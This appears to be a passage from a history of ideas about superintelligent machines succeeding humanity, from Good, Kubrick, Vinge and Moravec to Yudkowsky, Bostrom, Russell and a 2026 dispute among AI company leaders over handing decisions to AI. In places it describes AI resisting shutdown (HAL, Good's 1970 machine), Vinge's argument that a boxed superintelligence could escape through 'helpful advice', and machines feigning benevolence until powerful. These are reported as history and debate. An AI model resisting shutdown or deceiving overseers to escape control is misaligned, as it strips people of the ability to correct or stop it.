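In a memo of 22 September 1965, reproduced in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, the film director Stanley Kubrick wrote that he badly needed a "mad computer expert". He wanted help with the dialogue in the computer scenes of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and asked whether IBM could lend him somebody from England. The memo does not name Good, but The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, reports that Kubrick called on him while making the film.

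Good's contribution is less clear. According to the archive blog of Virginia Tech, where he later taught, the film's computer, HAL 9000, "presumably owed much" to him, but this is a guess. HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew after finding out that they may disconnect it. In 1970, two years after the film came out, Good described a machine that stops people from switching it off, so he may have taken the idea from Kubrick. Good's link with Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, is firmer, because Clarke answered one of Good's remarks in *Playboy* in 1968.

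Good's 1970 paper had little effect. He hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the dangers and the safeguards by 1980, according to the extract in lukeprog's timeline. Readers at the time noticed the paper mainly because it revealed some details of his secret wartime work with Turing. No article seems to have cited it for its ideas about ultraintelligent machines until 2012.

The 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated this sentence almost word for word in "The Ignorance Explosion", but he changed "depends" to "may depend" and added that the machine might instead "take over and render the human race redundant".

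That same year, in "Can robots be moral?", the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi discussed what he called Wiener's "slave paradox", the conflict between a slave's intelligence and his obedience. Versenyi argued that people could make an obedient robot perfectly safe only if they knew all their own purposes, including their purposes in every future situation. The alternative, a robot exactly like a human being, would know what harms people as well as anyone does but would be much less useful.

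### Moravec and Vinge

In *Mind Children* (1988), the American roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He accepted that they "threaten our existence", because even machines no smarter than people would have great advantages in any competition. He still thought people had little choice but to build them, because a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would eventually destroy a culture that stayed small. A culture that grew fast enough, he argued, had "a finite chance of surviving forever".

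The mathematics is sound. If a culture has a 10% chance of being destroyed in every century, its chance of lasting 50 centuries is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

But if growth halves the risk each century, its chance of lasting for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%.

Moravec's conclusion is close to Good's opening sentence, but it is about the survival of a culture rather than the survival of man. Machines could carry on a culture after the last person had died. Nothing in the passage suggests that Moravec took the argument from Good.

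In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) cited Moravec on computer hardware and quoted Good's 1965 paper and Ulam's recollection of von Neumann. He credited von Neumann with the word "singularity", though it may have been Ulam's, and gave it a new meaning. Ulam had written about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, while Vinge wrote that, for him, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

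Vinge's idea was also broader than Good's. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from a computer, from a large network that "wakes up", from close links between people and computers, or from improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his own idea. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is a reasonable criticism of the passage he quoted, but Good had pursued some of those consequences in the neglected paper of 1970. Vinge then gave his own argument that people could not keep such a machine locked up. Suppose that it thinks a million times as fast as its guards. A guard who takes ten seconds to answer a question keeps it waiting for what feels like

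10 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000 seconds,

or about 116 days. With that much time to think between replies, Vinge argued, it could find "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Good's machine of 1970 also escapes control by giving advice. Vinge probably reached the idea by himself, since he was quick to credit Good elsewhere. He even passed on Good's little-known "Meta-Golden Rule", that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

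### The Singularity Institute, Bostrom and Russell

The Singularity Institute, an American research group founded in 2000, took its name from Vinge's term and its starting point from Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) opens with Good's intelligence explosion and explains that later authors renamed it "the Singularity". Its references include Good's 1965 paper but not his 1970 one, and nothing by Turing or Wiener.

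Yudkowsky and colleagues discussed problems that Good and Wiener had raised. In 1959 Good had advised giving machines the aim of serving human beings. Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to make such an aim last while a machine rewrites itself. They rejected any fixed list of values, because a machine with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that a machine might instead do what people would have told it to do if they had known everything it knew. They also warned that a dangerous machine might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. Yudkowsky's institute was much like the association that Good had called for in 1970, but its founders do not seem to have known about his proposal.

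Yudkowsky wrote that "singularity" had had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) began, and had since picked up "unsavory connotations". He therefore told readers to forget the word and returned to Good's term. By 2013, he noted, people often used "singularity" for any general speed-up of the economy or technology, which is close to what Ulam had described in 1958.

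Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil with popularizing the idea of superintelligent machines, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom with making the intelligence explosion respectable. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014), in an extract on Bookmate, that Good "might have been the first to enunciate" the essentials of the scenario. The book's notes also cite Good's 1970 paper and Wiener's 1960 article, which had started to find new readers by then.

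Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, relied more on Turing and Wiener. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he quoted Turing's expectation that machines would take control and Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose put into a machine. But he argued that people cannot be sure they have stated their purposes correctly, so he wanted machines that were uncertain about what people want and therefore had a reason to let people correct them.

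Suppose that a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10. Acting at once has an expected value of

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2.

If it first lets an owner who knows the answer decide whether to switch it off, the bad outcome never happens, and the expected value rises to

0.6 × 10 = 6.

A machine whose goals match its owner's should therefore not disable its off switch. But the owner has to know whether to turn the machine off and have time to do it, and Wiener had warned that people might have neither the knowledge nor the time if the machine was fast.

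Russell's book shows that Wiener influenced at least one leading researcher. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* says that Wiener's concerns "have no doubt influenced" those of his successors in general, including Yudkowsky. The institute's 2010 paper gives a reason to doubt this, since Yudkowsky and his colleagues did not cite Wiener even where their arguments resembled his.

### What quotations leave out

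Good ended his famous passage by claiming that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. In his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complained that people quoting the passage almost always leave out this condition and the opening sentence about survival. An extract from the book appeared online as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

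Yudkowsky and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* both ended the quotation with a full stop after "make", where Good had a comma, so readers cannot tell that his condition is missing. The philosopher Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, kept the opening sentence but changed "ultraintelligent" to "super-intelligent" and dropped the condition. The technology writer Nicholas Carr, in Rough Type's *The last invention*, quoted the opening sentence in full and kept the condition, but paraphrased most of the rest.

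| Quotation of Good | Survival sentence | Docility condition |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Left out | Kept |
| Rough Type | Kept | Kept |
| Barrat | Kept | Kept |
| Yudkowsky | Left out | Left out |
| Bookmate's extract from Bostrom | Left out | Kept |
| Gray | Kept, with one word changed | Left out |
| History of Information | Left out | Left out |

Four of these seven keep the condition, so Barrat's "almost always" is probably too strong, although the seven are not a random sample. Leaving out the condition matters more in Gray's essay than in Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky was writing about how fast machines might improve, and he said in a footnote that whether a powerful machine is good or bad depends on its goals. In Gray's essay, without the condition, Good seems to have had no doubts in 1965, which makes his later change of mind look more dramatic.

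Even a quotation that keeps both parts can mislead someone who reads nothing else by Good. In 1959 Good named utopia and human extermination as the two possible outcomes, and in 1965 he said it was uncertain even whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. Yet Carr wrote that people had moved from "Existential Hope to Existential Risk" since Good's day, and that Good had not thought the bad outcome likely.

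Later writers have quoted Turing selectively for opposite purposes. Oxford University Press calls him "a voice of sanity" because he described the prospect of machines superseding people as "remote", but in the same BBC talk he also called that prospect a reason for anxiety. *Mocking AI Panic* presents his remark about turning off the power as poking fun at people's fears, although he went on to say that the species would still feel greatly humbled. By contrast, lukeprog quotes Turing's forecast that machines will take control but omits the reference to Butler's *Erewhon* that comes right after it, which is the main reason to think Turing might have been joking.

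### Good's change of mind

Barrat also reported that Good came to regret his opening sentence. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Virginia to talk to people who had known him. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, remembered that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She looked through his papers and gave Barrat a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. Good had submitted it with his acceptance speech, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony.

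Good wrote of himself in the third person, "He thinks we are lemmings." He now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

The evidence for this is one document that Barrat obtained privately. Barrat also made mistakes about Good's life. He put Good's wartime work at Bletchley Park in Hut 18, but according to The Guardian, it was in Hut Eight. He also traced the intelligence explosion to talks from 1962, although Good had described it at IBM in 1958. But Barrat quoted the autobiography directly, and Pendleton had no obvious reason to invent it. The autobiography also repeats Good's statement that man would probably build the "deus ex machina in his own image", which Good published in 1965 and which also appears in the abstract of his paper.

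Barrat called this a "U-turn", which is too strong. Good wrote only that he "suspects" the word should change, and he had taken extinction seriously since 1959. The outcome he expected seems to have changed, and he gave the same reason Cade had given in 1966, competition between countries.

### One tradition or several

Historians disagree about whether all these people belong to a single tradition. Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled a timeline for Less Wrong in 2012, concluded that the ideas did not come from "a Few Great Men" but "grew and mutated" as they passed from person to person over decades. He hoped that showing this would reduce hero worship. But a timeline lists similar ideas by date whether or not anyone passed them on, and Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute at the time, so he was looking for his own predecessors.

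A commenter called Dmytry objected that Muehlhauser had created a "cherry picked set" by leaving out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised such ideas before 1993, and Dmytry replied that nobody criticises an idea until somebody promotes it. Both overlooked Samuel, who published his refutation of Wiener in 1960.

Other scholars look for the origins much earlier. Thomas Moynihan argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that people first understood human extinction as a real possibility during the Enlightenment. Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, begins with the ancient Greeks and divides the history into "existential moods". According to Wikipedia's *Émile P. Torres*, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also coined the label "TESCREAL" for seven modern movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they criticise as a related group. Grba (2025), in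 *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces one long habit of bold claims back to the first AI researchers and blames it partly on vague theories and partly on opportunism.

Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier describe transhumanism, the project of using technology to improve human beings radically, as more divided. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, they trace it to two socialist scientists in 1920s Britain, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who expected biology to remake humanity. Most scholars date it from after 1945 and connect it with cybernetics and AI. Bell and Taillandier argue that the movement's centre shifted over the following decades from socialism to liberalism, from Britain to the United States, and from biology towards computing. They call it an "ideological constellation" rather than a single ideology. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier identifies three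 partly conflicting pictures of the future among mainly American transhumanists since the 1960s. One depends on individual liberty, another on the market, and the third on adding up people's interests over the long term.

These scholars are partly discussing different things, since a person can fear extinction without wanting to improve humanity, and Wiener belongs in neither of the groups that Bell and Taillandier describe. On the narrower question of machines succeeding people, the citations suggest two groups with few links between them. The first was Turing, Good, Wiener and their colleagues, who knew one another, and the second was the writers who followed Vinge, who read one another's work. At first, the second group took mostly one passage by Good and one sentence by Ulam from the first. Later readers added Cade, much of Wiener and the rest of Good after they had worked out similar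 arguments themselves. Clarke is a link to an older group, since he called Bernal's 1929 book the "most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made".

### Handing over decisions today

Some people still welcome succession, as McCulloch did. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should "prepare for, but not fear" an inevitable succession from humanity to AI. Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason not to fear it. Many people who think machines might replace humanity regard this as a catastrophe. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95% chance of annihilation.

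In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about the narrower question of whether people should willingly hand over some decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Supporters of handing over such decisions compared them to driving, arguing that people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers.

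Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball of OpenAI said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but added, "People don't always think it's good." Elon Musk expected people to become "like pet Labradors", which is almost exactly the future Butler described in 1863.

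Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The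 Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but some decisions involve both. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps on principles "derived from human values". Deciding who gets what is a task, but it is also a large part of government. Good's oracles of 1962 gained influence in a similar way, by giving economic and political advice that people found sensible. Altman and Wang face the same difficulty, because their companies also sell systems that take over more and more decisions, and a promise to keep people in control leaves open which decisions people will keep.

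Amodei wanted people to supervise AI systems that help build their successors, a limit that directly concerns Good's argument. He said that without supervision, the systems might improve faster than anyone could control or adapt to. Anthropic had already said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September.
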